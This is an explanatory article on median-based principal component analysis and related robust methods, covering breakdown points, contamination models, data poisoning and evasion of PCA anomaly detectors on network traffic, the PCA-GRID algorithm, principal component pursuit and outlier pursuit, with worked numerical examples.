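# Median-based PCA and robust statistics against outliers and adversarial data

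## What are PCA, outliers and poisoned data?

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that describes data with many variables using the few directions along which the data vary most. Scientists and engineers use it to compress data, plot them and detect unusual observations. PCA uses means and variances, which are very sensitive to extreme values, so a few faulty or malicious points can change the directions it finds. Median-based PCA replaces the mean with the median, and the variance with another measure of spread, the median absolute deviation. It belongs to robust statistics, the study of how to make reliable estimates from data that are partly wrong.

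### Directions of largest variance

A measurement of m variables is a point in m-dimensional space, and a table of such measurements is a cloud of points. Principal component analysis (PCA) first subtracts the mean of each variable, which moves the centre of the cloud to zero. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud has the largest variance. Each later component is the direction of largest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier components, until there are as many components as variables. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the results as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. Let Y be the centred table with one row per observation. The first component is the unit vector v that maximises ‖Yv‖, the length of the vector Yv, because ‖Yv‖² is proportional to the variance along v.

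A few components often carry nearly all of the variance. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) applied PCA to traffic on two backbone networks, the operator Sprint's European network and the American research network Abilene. Each row of data held ten minutes of traffic on 49 Sprint links or 41 Abilene links, so a week gave 1,008 rows. Three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance. In the Sprint week that the paper plots, the first two followed the daily rhythm of use that all links share.

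That regularity makes a detector possible. The leading components span what Lakhina and colleagues call the normal subspace, and the part of a measurement outside it is the residual. The detector finds a new measurement's residual by subtracting its projection onto the normal subspace, and raises an alarm if the residual's squared length exceeds a threshold.

For example, suppose the traffic on two links rises and falls together in the ratio four to three, so that the normal subspace is the line through the mean in the direction (0.8, 0.6). A measurement that lies (10, 5) above the mean has the projection (8.8, 6.6) and the residual (1.2, −1.6), whose squared length is 4. A measurement that lies (5, 10) above the mean has the projection (8, 6) and the residual (−3, 4), whose squared length is 25. A threshold of 9 on the squared length therefore flags only the second measurement. The total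 traffic is the same in both cases, but the second measurement deviates more from the usual ratio between the links.

Lakhina and colleagues set their detector's threshold with a formula that fixes the false-alarm rate when the data follow a multivariate normal distribution. At the 99.9% level, the detector caught all nine large anomalies in one Sprint week and raised one false alarm in the 999 remaining intervals. On Abilene, it caught five of six and raised ten false alarms in the other 1,002 intervals. These anomalies occurred in ordinary operation, and the test included no traffic designed to deceive the detector.

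Whether PCA detects an anomaly depends on the direction of the fitted subspace. In the same paper, Lakhina and colleagues point out that an anomaly lying wholly inside the normal subspace has no residual, so it goes undetected whatever its size. They considered perfect alignment very unlikely, but partial alignment also makes detection harder. If only a tenth of an anomaly's length lies outside the normal subspace, the anomaly must be ten times as large to guarantee detection as one that lies wholly outside.

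A single observation can change the direction of the first component. For example, if 99 points have variance 4 horizontally and variance 1 vertically, with no correlation, the first component is horizontal. If one point is added directly above the centre at height t, its contribution to the vertical variance grows with t². Once t exceeds about 17.3, the vertical variance is larger than the horizontal variance and the first component becomes vertical. A detector that keeps only one component would then treat vertical movement as normal. A later vertical jump of 15 units would have a squared residual of zero, compared with 225 under the clean fit.

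### What one extreme value does to a mean and a median

The weakness is easiest to see in one dimension. The median of a list is its middle value when sorted. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from that median. For the list 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, the median is 8. The sorted distances from it are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, so the MAD is 2. The table shows what happens when someone replaces the 7 with a much larger number.

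| Data | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 | 8 | 2.6 | 8 | 2 |
| 7 becomes 120 | 24.1 | 42.3 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 becomes 1,200 | 178.4 | 450.5 | 9 | 3 |

The mean and the standard deviation follow the false value upwards without limit. The median and the MAD move one step and stay there, since only the rank of the false value matters to them and not its size. (For normally distributed data the MAD is about 0.67 standard deviations, so analysts multiply it by 1.4826 to put the two on one scale.)

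The inflated standard deviation also makes the outlier harder to detect. In the last row, the value 1,200 lies only 2.27 standard deviations from the mean, so the common rule of flagging anything beyond three standard deviations would miss it. No single value in a list of seven can exceed that threshold, however extreme it is. However, 1,200 lies 397 MADs from the median.

One standard measure of this resistance is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. For the mean of n values it is 1/n, which tends to zero as the sample grows. For the median it is one half. With three of the seven values corrupted, the median still lies within the range of the four uncorrupted ones, but with four corrupted it can take any value. The MAD also has a breakdown point of one half in large samples, but like any measure of spread, it can fail by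 falling to zero as well as by growing without limit. Replacing 4, 6 and 12 in the original list with three more copies of 8 makes more than half of the values equal, which gives a MAD of zero. No reasonable estimator of a centre can have a breakdown point above one half, because once false values form the majority, nothing in the data distinguishes the true ones.

The influence function describes the effect of very light contamination on an estimate. It is the change in the estimate when a tiny share of data at the point x is mixed into a distribution, divided by that share, as the share shrinks to zero. For the mean, it equals x minus the mean, so its size grows without bound as x moves away. The variance, on which PCA depends, is more sensitive to distant points because its influence function grows with the square of that distance. For the median of a normal distribution, the influence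 never exceeds about 1.25 standard deviations in either direction.

The bias lies between these two measures and is the distance by which contamination shifts an estimate that has not broken down. Even an estimate with a breakdown point of one half can shift when less than half the data is contaminated. In the table, one false value in seven moved the median from 8 to 9 and raised the MAD by half.

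### Accidents, fixed contamination and an attacker who sees the data

Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, lists curation errors, statistical models that do not fit the data, and deliberate attacks as sources of bad data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, add natural outliers, which are common in biological datasets. Accidental errors can do serious damage, as when a sensor stuck at its maximum badly distorts a mean, but unlike an attacker's data, they are not chosen to do the most harm.

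The statistician Peter Huber introduced one of the earliest formal models of contamination in 1964. Each observation comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from a contaminating distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where ε is the contamination fraction. Q can be any distribution, and an adversary may even choose it with the estimation algorithm in mind, according to the definition in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023). But the adversary must choose Q before the sample is drawn, and the contaminating points are independent of the clean ones. The adversary can only add points, not remove them. The number of contaminating points is random, and ε times the sample size is only its expected value, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out.

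The strong contamination model removes these restraints. It starts with n genuine observations from the true distribution. An adversary who knows that distribution and the algorithm inspects all the observations, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Being able to delete data makes him more powerful, because he can remove genuine values on one side of the centre and add false ones on the other. He is adaptive in two senses. He sees the sample before corrupting it, which is the meaning in statistics, and he knows the defence and designs his data against it, which is the more common meaning in computer security.

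Researchers are still studying how much an adversary gains from seeing the sample before corrupting it. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) derives from a general theorem that Huber's model is equivalent to a variant in which the adversary sees the clean points first. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* finds sharp separations between adversaries that see the sample and those that don't when testing a hypothesis about a mean. The results are compatible because the equivalence allows for a larger sample, while the separations concern how large a sample the test needs.

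Few real attackers have all the powers of the strong model. For example, someone who sends traffic through a network can add to the operator's measurements but cannot erase what other customers sent. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, nevertheless follow the custom in security research of erring on the side of overestimating the attacker. They assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and often has partial or complete information about the training data, for instance from eavesdropping on the network while the defender collects the data.

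### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can also act either before or after a model or detector is fitted. Poisoning corrupts the data used to fit it. Evasion leaves the fit unchanged and crafts an input that the detector will misjudge. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, likewise places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage.

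Barreno and colleagues use spam filters to illustrate the difference between poisoning and evasion. In their poisoning example, a spammer who plans to advertise watches first sends harmless messages that contain the advertisement's words in a different order. If the defender retrains the filter on these messages, it learns to associate those words with legitimate mail and lets the advertisement through. In the evasion example, the spammer disguises the advertisement without altering the training data. Both examples end in a false negative, an attack that the detector misses. An attacker can also use poisoning to make the filter block legitimate mail until its owner switches it off.

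To poison a residual detector, the poisoner adds measurements during the fitting period that pull the normal subspace towards the planned attack, much as the one high point distorted the result for the other 99. The evader leaves the subspace unchanged and spreads the attack traffic over the links so that little of it lies outside the subspace. Robust fitting methods, such as median-based PCA, defend against poisoning. The grid-search algorithm PCA-GRID is one way to find the directions for median-based PCA.

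### What a guarantee against arbitrary contamination covers

Robust statistics was developed to deal with errors, but its guarantees also hold against deliberate attacks. Barreno and colleagues explain that the analyst knows nothing about the source of part of the data, so the theory bounds its effect by assuming the worst and treating that source as an adversary. Kamath states a typical result for the median. Suppose n values are drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and a strong adversary replaces a fraction ε of them, where ε is below one third. With probability at least 95%, the median then lies within a constant multiple of (1/√n + ε) of the true mean. This bound holds for any choice of false values, whether they come from a broken sensor or a well-informed attacker.

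The second term of that bound does not shrink as the sample grows, and Diakonikolas and Kane show that no estimator can remove it. If two normal distributions have means that differ by an amount proportional to ε, an adversary can choose a contaminating distribution for each so that the two mixtures are identical. It would then be impossible to tell which mean is the true one, even with unlimited data. This holds even in Huber's weaker model. More data reduce only the error due to chance, and the size of the error due to the attacker depends on the estimator.

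The guarantee also assumes that the uncorrupted data are well behaved. Diakonikolas and Kane give a counterexample in which each distribution has only one value with positive probability. That value is the mean, and it occurs with probability ε. Without corruption, the analyst can find the mean by waiting for a value to appear twice. An adversary who may replace a fraction ε of the sample can delete every copy of that value, which leaves no information about the mean.

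Finally, the bound covers only the quantity that the analyst estimated. Accurate estimates of the median traffic on each link do not guarantee accurate principal directions. Even a small bound on the error of those directions does not bound the share of attacks that the detector misses, which also depends on the threshold and on how the attack lies relative to the subspace. The guarantee does not cover evasion, because the crafted input was never part of the sample. Even a subspace fitted to clean data has directions in which an anomaly leaves no residual.

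## How does median-based PCA work?

Median-based PCA follows the same steps as ordinary PCA, but measures both the centre and the spread of the data with medians. It centres the data, finds the direction in which they spread most, removes that direction and repeats the search in what is left. A few outliers change the resulting directions much less than in ordinary PCA, but the directions are harder to compute and less precise when the data are clean.

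### Centre, direction, removal

Median-based PCA usually centres the data on the spatial median, the point m with the smallest total distance ‖x₁ − m‖ + … + ‖xₙ − m‖ to the observations x₁, …, xₙ. The mean minimises the total of the squared distances, which gives distant points far more weight. Each observation pulls the spatial median towards itself with the same force, so moving an outlier further away along the same line doesn't strengthen its pull. Another option is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each variable separately, but its position relative to the data depends on the choice of axes. The spatial median rotates with the data, which suits PCA because PCA looks for new axes.

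The next step is to choose a direction. The projection of an observation x onto a unit vector v is the number v·x, which gives the position of x along v. Projecting all n observations gives a list of n numbers, and the MAD of that list measures the spread in that direction. The first component, v₁, is the unit vector v that maximises MAD(v·x₁, …, v·xₙ). Fritz and Filzmoser point out in *Robust Principal Component Analysis by Projection Pursuit* that the robust estimation happens only in one dimension, along the direction of the projection. The method therefore avoids estimating a robust covariance matrix, which is slow with many variables and runs into further problems when there are more variables than observations.

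Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation on normally distributed data. This does not affect which direction is chosen, because it scales the spread in every direction equally, but it matters when the analyst reports the size of a component or sets a threshold.

The analyst subtracts from each centred observation its projection on v₁, leaving only the part perpendicular to v₁. The second component is the direction in which the remaining data have the largest MAD. The analyst repeats these steps until there are k components. These k directions span the normal subspace, which passes through m, and the residuals are computed from it as in ordinary PCA.

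The choice of centre affects the residuals more than it affects the directions. The MAD subtracts the median of each list of projections, so shifting all the data doesn't change it. But if the directions are right and the centre is wrong, the subspace runs parallel to the data, and every genuine observation has a residual.

If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, the MAD of every projection is the same multiple of its standard deviation, so the direction of largest MAD is also the direction of largest variance. With unlimited clean data, median-based PCA and standard PCA would then agree. They can disagree on clean data when the shape of the distribution differs between directions.

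### Ten points and two axes

A small example shows the difference. Nine points have x-values from −4 to 4 in whole steps and corresponding y-values of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so they form a narrow horizontal band. A tenth point lies at (0, 40).

| Data | Variance along x | Variance along y | MAD along x | MAD along y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine points | 7.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
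| With (0, 40) added | 6.7 | 160 | 2 | 0.5 |

The covariance of x and y is zero with or without the tenth point, so the first component of ordinary PCA lies along one of the axes. Adding the tenth point turns it by 90 degrees, from x to y. The MADs (here without the factor of 1.4826) do not change, and would not change even if the tenth point were at (0, 4,000), so x still ranks above y. The mean moves to (0, 4), where there are no data, while the spatial median stays at (0, 0).

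The table compares only the two axes, but the method searches all directions. For the ten points, the MAD is largest about 4.2 degrees from the x-axis, where it reaches 2.46. The tilt can be in either direction because the points are symmetrical about the y-axis. The robust first component is therefore nearly horizontal. It would be tilted even without the outlier. For the nine clean points, the MAD is largest 14 degrees from the x-axis, at 2.06, whereas ordinary PCA finds the x-axis exactly.

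### From Li and Chen to PCA-GRID

Median-based PCA builds on projection pursuit, which searches for the projections of a dataset that maximise a chosen index. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) credits projection pursuit to Friedman and Tukey, whose 1974 index was meant to reveal structure that a normal distribution lacks. Ordinary PCA is projection pursuit with variance as the index. In 1985, Li and Chen proposed replacing the variance with a robust measure of spread, which gave robust PCA by projection pursuit.

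Later accounts disagree about which measure Li and Chen used. *Projection pursuit based generalized betas accounting for higher order co-moment effects* (2019) names the MAD and dates the first version to 1981. Patak (1990), in *Robust principal component analysis via projection pursuit*, and *Cauchy robust principal component analysis with applications to high-deimensional data sets* (2022) both name an M-estimate of scale. An M-estimate of scale is a spread s for which the average of some function of (value − centre)/s equals a fixed number. If the function has an upper limit, so does the effect of any single value. The MAD is itself an M-estimate of scale, as Bali, Boente and colleagues (2011) note in *Robust functional principal components*, so the accounts differ less than they seem to. For the MAD, the function is 0 for values closer to the centre than s and 1 for values further away,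 and its average must equal one half.

Li and Chen's definition does not specify how to find the best direction. In ordinary PCA, the best direction is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which standard software computes directly. No such formula exists for the MAD, and there are infinitely many directions to try. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Principal Components Based on Projection Pursuit* (Croux and Ruiz-Gazen, 1996) offered an early practical method. *High breakdown estimators for principal components* (Croux and Ruiz-Gazen, 2005) gave a simple explicit version, which tries only the directions from the centre through each observation. For the ten points above, the vertical direction through the outlier has a MAD of only 0.5, so it ranks below the direction through (4, 0.5), whose MAD is 2.42.

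Fritz and Filzmoser describe two weaknesses of this shortcut. It may be imprecise when there are few observations, or few relative to the number of variables, because the best direction may pass close to none of them. It can also reduce the measure of spread to zero, because each chosen direction passes through an observation, and removing that direction leaves the observation exactly at the centre. With 20 observations of 15 variables, for instance, the first 11 components would put 11 observations, more than half, at the centre, so the MAD would be zero in every remaining direction.

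Croux, Filzmoser and Oliveira (2007), in *Algorithms for Projection-Pursuit Robust Principal Component Analysis*, found that the existing algorithm performed poorly with many variables, which are typical of chemical data. Their alternative, PCA-GRID, no longer takes its candidate directions from the observations. It searches one plane at a time:

1. Sort the variables from the largest MAD to the smallest, and start with the axis of the first variable as the current direction a.
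2. Take the plane spanned by a and the axis e of the next variable. For each angle θ on a regular grid, compute the MAD of the projections on cos θ · a + sin θ · e, rescaled to length one. The direction with the largest MAD becomes the new a.
3. Repeat step 2 with every remaining variable. This completes one cycle.
4. Run further cycles with a narrower range of angles. Stop after a fixed number of cycles, or when the MAD hardly improves.

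The step that narrows the range of angles was added to the original algorithm later, according to the manual for pcaPP, a package for the statistical language R (Filzmoser, Fritz and Kalcher (2024), in *Robust PCA by Projection Pursuit*). The first cycle covers angles from −90 to 90 degrees, the second covers −45 to 45 degrees around the current direction, and each later cycle covers half the range of the one before. By default, the software uses 25 angles and at most ten cycles.

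The ten points have only one plane to search. The first cycle tests 25 angles, spaced 7.2 degrees apart from −90 degrees upwards. The best direction is 10.8 degrees from the x-axis, with a MAD of 2.36. The second cycle, with steps of 3.6 degrees, reaches 5.4 degrees and a MAD of 2.44. The third reaches 4.5 degrees and a MAD of 2.45, close to the true maximum of 2.46 at 4.2 degrees.

Searching in planes keeps the computation manageable. For the 49 links of the Sprint network, ten cycles would need about 12,000 evaluations of the MAD per component. A direction in 49 dimensions has 48 independent angles, so trying every combination of 25 values per angle would take 25⁴⁸ evaluations, a number with 68 digits.

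### Where the robustness comes from

The protection against outliers comes from the MAD, not from the search itself. Users of pcaPP can run the same grid search with the standard deviation, and one example in the manual does this to obtain the classical result for comparison. On the ten points, such a search would find the y-axis, where the standard deviation is 12.7, compared with 2.6 along the x-axis.

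According to Croux and Ruiz-Gazen, Li and Chen proved that the estimator has the same breakdown point as its measure of spread. With the MAD, the breakdown point is one half in large samples, so a minority of false points cannot make the spread arbitrarily large in any direction.

Outliers can bias a component's direction even when its size stays within bounds, and Patak criticises Li and Chen for studying only the bias in size. Suppose there are seven false points at (0, 40) instead of one. Because all seven have x = 0, they reduce the MAD along x from 2 to 0.5. They also raise the MAD along y from 0.5 to 1. The vertical axis now ranks first, although only 7 of the 16 points are false and both MADs are far below 40.

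### Masking and the alarm threshold

Outliers can inflate the standard deviation so much that they no longer stand out, an effect statisticians call masking. For example, the false value of 1,200 in a list of seven lay only 2.27 standard deviations from the mean.

Outliers are harder to detect when there are several, because they hide one another. In a small sample, an outlier can lie only so many standard deviations from the mean, and *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) shows that this limit falls as the number of outliers rises. In a sample of 20, a single outlier can reach 4.2 standard deviations, but two outliers at the same extreme value can reach only 2.9. A rule that flags values beyond three standard deviations can therefore catch a single outlier but would miss the pair. Some papers, such as *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), use "masking" only for this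 case, where one outlier hides the effect of another.

Outliers can cause masking in PCA by changing the fitted direction as well as the scale. Ordinary PCA fits a vertical line through the mean (0, 4) of the ten points. The outlier at (0, 40) lies on this line, so its residual is zero. The largest residuals, of length 4, belong to the genuine points at the two ends of the band. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, use the term "swamping" when good data are wrongly flagged as outliers. They also report a real case of masking, in the spectra of 180 archaeological glass vessels measured at 750 wavelengths. ROBPCA, a robust method that combines projection pursuit with a robust covariance estimate, found a substantial number of outlying vessels that classical PCA missed because these outliers had tilted its subspace towards themselves.

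Fitting the subspace robustly is not enough, because an alarm also needs a threshold, which usually comes from the residuals of the same contaminated data. Suppose the fit to the ten points has correctly found the x-axis, so the residuals are the values of y. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 12.7, so a limit three standard deviations above the mean is about 42. The outlier at 40 falls below this limit, as would any later anomaly of 30 or 35. The median of the residuals is 0.25 and their scaled MAD (with the factor of 1.4826) is 0.74, so a limit three scaled MADs above the median is about 2.5, which is low enough to flag the outlier and all the later anomalies.

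The detector of Lakhina and colleagues has the same weakness, because it computes its threshold from the variances of the components outside the normal subspace. The median-based detector that researchers later tested on network traffic therefore used a robust threshold too, derived from a Laplace distribution fitted with the median and the MAD.

Rousseeuw and Hubert use a second measure, the score distance, for outliers that lie inside the normal subspace and so leave no residual. It measures how far an observation's projection onto the subspace lies from the centre, relative to the robust spread of all the projections. An observation with a large score distance and a small residual follows the usual pattern but at an extreme magnitude, as when traffic doubles on all links at once. An observation that is large on both measures is the kind that tilts the subspace fitted by classical PCA.

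*Robust Principal Components based on Projection Pursuit (PP)*, Todorov's manual page for another R implementation of PCA-GRID, gives 0.975 as the default level for the cutoffs on both distances. If the assumed distribution holds, 2.5% of ordinary observations exceed each cutoff. In a week of 1,008 ten-minute intervals, the residuals alone would produce about 25 false alarms, compared with about one at the 99.9% level.

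### What the method costs on clean data

The median and the MAD use less of the information in a sample than the mean and the standard deviation do, so they vary more from one clean sample to the next. Statisticians express this as efficiency, the ratio of the variances of two estimates in large samples. On normally distributed data, the median is 64% as efficient as the mean, and the MAD only 37% as efficient as the standard deviation. These figures appear in *A New 1.4GHz Radio Continuum Map of the Sky* (2013), a survey whose data contained severe outliers from radio interference, the Sun, the Moon and satellites. The astronomers considered the MAD's efficiency too low and switched to a different robust measure. With normal data, an analyst who uses the MAD needs about 2.7 times as many observations to measure spread as precisely as the standard deviation does, so a week of 1,008 intervals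 gives the precision that the standard deviation would give with about 370.

The loss is even greater for the principal directions, according to Bali and colleagues, who cite work by Cui, He and Ng. This is because the influence function of the MAD jumps. On normal data, a value slightly less than 0.67 standard deviations from the median lowers the MAD, and a value slightly further out raises it by the same amount. As the search rotates the direction, observations keep crossing this boundary, and each crossing can change which of two neighbouring directions has the larger MAD. The 14-degree error on the nine clean points shows how imprecise the result can be in a small sample. *Asymptotic distributions of principal components based on robust dispersions* (Cui, 2003) also explains why the measure of spread needs a continuous influence function.

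Other measures of spread avoid the jump. Bali and colleagues recommend M-estimates of scale with a smooth, bounded function. These also have a breakdown point of one half. Citing a 1994 result by Croux, Bali and colleagues say that a well-chosen function gives an M-estimate both a high breakdown point and high efficiency, a combination Patak had argued was impossible. The pcaPP package offers another alternative, Qn, which takes roughly the first quartile of the distances between all pairs of values and has the same breakdown point. The package's default is still the MAD.

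The jumps also make the search harder. Fritz (2006), in *PCA by Projection Pursuit*, shows both measures of spread for a small dataset with outliers as the direction rotates. The standard deviation stays between 0.62 and 0.67, while the MAD ranges from 0.25 to 0.70 and so separates the directions much more clearly. However, the MAD drops from its peak to 0.61, climbs back to 0.66 and then drops again, so a method that only moves uphill could stop at the lower peak. The wide grid of the first cycle reduces this risk in each plane, but the best direction overall may still lie outside all the planes that PCA-GRID searches.

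Gradient-based methods face a related difficulty. The median depends on only one or two observations at a time, so small changes to the others don't affect it. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (2026) notes that the resulting gradients are often sparse and unstable, which makes median-based objectives hard to build into deep neural networks.

The search is not exact, and there is little theory about how close it comes to the best directions. *Robust computation of linear models by convex relaxation* (2012) found only one version of projection-pursuit PCA that provably comes close to the maximum at each step, and no overall guarantee for any of the algorithms. McCoy and Tropp studied an easier version to analyse in *Two Proposals for Robust PCA using Semidefinite Programming* (2010), and *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery* (2018) reports that their algorithm finds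 an approximate global maximum. But their algorithm maximises the mean absolute deviation, which has a breakdown point of zero, so a single extreme value can dominate it. Errors also carry over from one component to the next. Each new direction must be perpendicular to the earlier ones, so if the first is 10 degrees off in a two-dimensional dataset, the second is too.

Even in clean data, the MAD is zero when more than half of the values are identical. For example, a network link that is idle 60% of the time has a MAD of zero, however much its traffic varies in the remaining 40%. The method would rank its axis below that of a link whose traffic fluctuates constantly but only slightly. A threshold based on the MAD of such values would also be zero, so any departure from the usual value would raise an alarm.

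Even when the MAD is not zero, it can understate variation that is real but rare. Suppose traffic on a link normally fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1, and a scheduled backup adds 100 units in one interval out of ten. The standard deviation of the whole series is about 30, but its scaled MAD is only about 1.1. Ordinary PCA would probably include the backups in the normal subspace, but median-based PCA would rank this link below one that fluctuates steadily with a standard deviation of 5. If the link falls outside the normal subspace, every backup leaves a large residual and can set off a false alarm.

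Rousseeuw and Hubert warn against treating outliers as errors. In a cluster of 47 stars, four giants make an ordinary regression line slope the wrong way. Their measurements are correct, but they belong to a different population from the other stars. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend investigating such points before deciding what to do with them, because one cannot tell a giant star from a faulty reading by the distances alone.

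## Which kinds of bad data does each robust PCA method withstand?

"Robust PCA" covers methods that withstand different kinds of bad data. *Closed-Form, Provable, and Robust PCA via Leverage Statistics and Innovation Search* (Rahmani and Li, 2021) distinguishes errors in scattered cells of a table from errors that affect whole observations. In a table of network traffic, a counter that occasionally misreads one link produces scattered bad cells, while a monitoring failure that corrupts the readings for every link for ten minutes produces a bad row.

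Median-based PCA, which PCA-GRID approximates, withstands bad rows. Its breakdown point is half the rows, so a row with one corrupted cell counts as much toward that limit as a fully corrupted row.

### Scattered errors in a low-rank table

Principal component pursuit is a defence against scattered bad cells. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, start from a table M that is the sum of two unknown tables, L₀ and S₀. L₀ has low rank, which means that its rows all lie in a subspace of few dimensions. S₀ is sparse: most of its cells are zero, and the others hold errors of any size. Searching directly for the lowest rank and the fewest errors is intractable for large tables, so principal component pursuit solves a convex problem instead:

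minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M.

The nuclear norm ‖L‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of L, which measure how much of the table lies along each principal direction. A table that lies along only a few directions has few singular values above zero. The norm ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the cells of S. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Candès and colleagues recommend 1/√n, where n is the number of rows or columns, whichever is larger.

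The split is only meaningful if L₀ is not itself sparse. A table with a single nonzero cell is both sparse and low-rank, so it could belong to either part. Candès and colleagues therefore require incoherence, which means the singular vectors of L₀ are spread over many rows and columns. For an n × n table of rank r with singular vectors in U and V, no row of U or V may have a squared length above μr/n, and no cell of UVᵀ may exceed √(μr)/n in absolute value. A small μ means the vectors are well spread.

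The errors must also fall in random positions, with every set of cells of the same size equally likely. Under these conditions, the method recovers L₀ and S₀ exactly with high probability, even if a constant fraction of the cells is wrong. The rank may be as high as a constant times n/(μ(log n)²). The theorem doesn't give values for these constants, but Candès and colleagues tested the method on square tables with 500 to 3,000 rows. They added errors of +1 or −1 to 5% or 10% of the cells. In the smallest tables, genuine values were typically around 0.01, so the errors were about 100 times as large. The recovered low-rank part differed from the true one by less than one part in 100,000.

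The theorem allows errors of any size and sign but requires their positions to be random, and an attacker can usually choose the positions. Candès and colleagues compare their result with a condition by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that doesn't require random positions. For a rank-one table with 10,000 rows, 10,000 columns and the best possible μ of 1, that condition allows at most eight errors per column, or less than 0.1% of the cells.

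Repeated errors are a particular problem because they form a low-rank pattern themselves. Suppose an attacker adds s units of traffic to each of the same 10 links in 200 intervals of the Sprint table, which has 49 links and 1,008 intervals. This affects 4% of the cells. Keeping the attack in S adds 2,000s/√1,008, or about 63s, to the objective. Moving it to L adds at most √2,000 · s, or about 45s, through the nuclear norm. The true split therefore does not minimise the objective, whatever the size of s.

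Candès and colleagues saw a similar effect in a harmless setting when they separated moving people from the background in 200 frames of airport video. The moving people appeared in the sparse part, but a person who stood still throughout ended up in the background.

Real data also contain small errors in every cell. In *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) prove that a relaxed version tolerates such noise, with an error proportional to the noise level. The recommended λ may not be the best one for detecting attacks. In *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks*, Paffenroth, Kay and Servi (2018) tuned λ on labelled network packets from two attack scenarios. On a third scenario, not used for tuning, they report a false-positive rate close to zero and a reasonable detection rate.

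### Whole corrupted observations

Outlier pursuit changes the penalty so that it applies to whole observations. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, store each observation as a column, so they describe the bad observations as corrupted columns. Their method splits the table M into a low-rank part L and a part C that is zero except in those columns:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖C‖₁,₂, subject to L + C = M.

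Here ‖C‖₁,₂ is the sum of the lengths of the columns of C. Once a column has a nonzero cell, changing its other cells adds relatively little to this sum, so the penalty favours a few heavily corrupted observations over many lightly corrupted ones.

The outliers can have any values and any positions in the table. If γ is their share and r is the dimension of the true subspace, outlier pursuit recovers that subspace exactly when

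γ/(1 − γ) ≤ 9/(121μr).

It also identifies every outlier outside the subspace. The incoherence constant μ now measures only how evenly the genuine observations support each direction. If only one observation supports a direction, as a rare backup might in network traffic, μ is very large and the guarantee is of little use.

Lakhina and colleagues needed roughly four components for their traffic data. With r = 4 and μ = 1, the guarantee allows up to 1.8% of observations to be corrupted, or 18 of the 1,008 intervals, if the genuine data lie exactly in the subspace. For noisy data, Xu and colleagues replace 9/121 with 9/1,024, which lowers the limit to two intervals.

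Without further assumptions about the genuine data, no method can guarantee exact recovery once γ reaches 1/(r + 1), which is 20% for r = 4. Suppose the true subspace is a plane (r = 2), and the genuine points lie along two lines in it, with a third of all data on each. The attacker places the remaining third along another line outside the plane. Any two of the three lines span a plane, so no method can tell from the data alone which plane is the true one. The higher breakdown point of median-based PCA does not contradict this limit, because that breakdown point concerns only the size of a component.

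Xu and colleagues also found that random outliers were much easier to handle than coordinated ones. In a test with 400 points in 400 dimensions, their method recovered a 20-dimensional subspace despite 100 random outliers. When all the outliers were copies of one point, it succeeded only if the product of r and γ stayed below a constant, as the theory predicts. On images of handwritten digits, the method found all 11 7s among 220 1s, but also flagged two unusually written 1s.

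### Sums of absolute projections

L1-PCA uses absolute values where ordinary PCA uses squares. One form finds the unit vector v that maximises |v·x₁| + … + |v·xₙ|. This gives distant points less weight than ordinary PCA does, but doesn't limit that weight. A point at distance R from the origin can add up to R to the sum, while the clean points together can never add more than the sum of their lengths, so a single point that is far enough away determines the direction.

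The earlier example, with nine points in a horizontal band and one at (0, 40), shows this effect. L1-PCA finds the x-axis exactly for the nine clean points. Adding the tenth point turns that direction by about 66 degrees, compared with 90 degrees in ordinary PCA. If the tenth point moves to (0, 4,000), the L1 direction also becomes vertical.

Another form of L1-PCA minimises the sum of the distances from the points to the fitted line. In ordinary PCA, maximising squared projections and minimising squared residuals give the same answer, but without the squares they can give different answers. This second form also fails here, because the distances from the ten points to the x-axis add up to 44 and those to the y-axis add up to only 20, so the y-axis, which passes through the outlier, fits better.

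### Medians over blocks of data

The median-of-means PCA in *Robust Principal Component Analysis* (Paul, Chakraborty and Das, 2021) uses a median differently from median-based PCA. It randomly divides N observations into L blocks of equal size. For each candidate subspace, it computes the mean squared residual in every block and takes the median of these L means. It then selects the subspace with the smallest median.

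For example, suppose the ten points fall into five blocks of two neighbouring points, with the outlier in the last block. For the x-axis, the mean squared residuals are 0.25, 0.25, 0.125, 0.25 and about 800, so their median is 0.25. For the y-axis, they are 12.5, 2.5, 0.5, 6.5 and 8, so their median is 6.5. The outlier affects only one block, so the x-axis has the smaller median and the method selects it.

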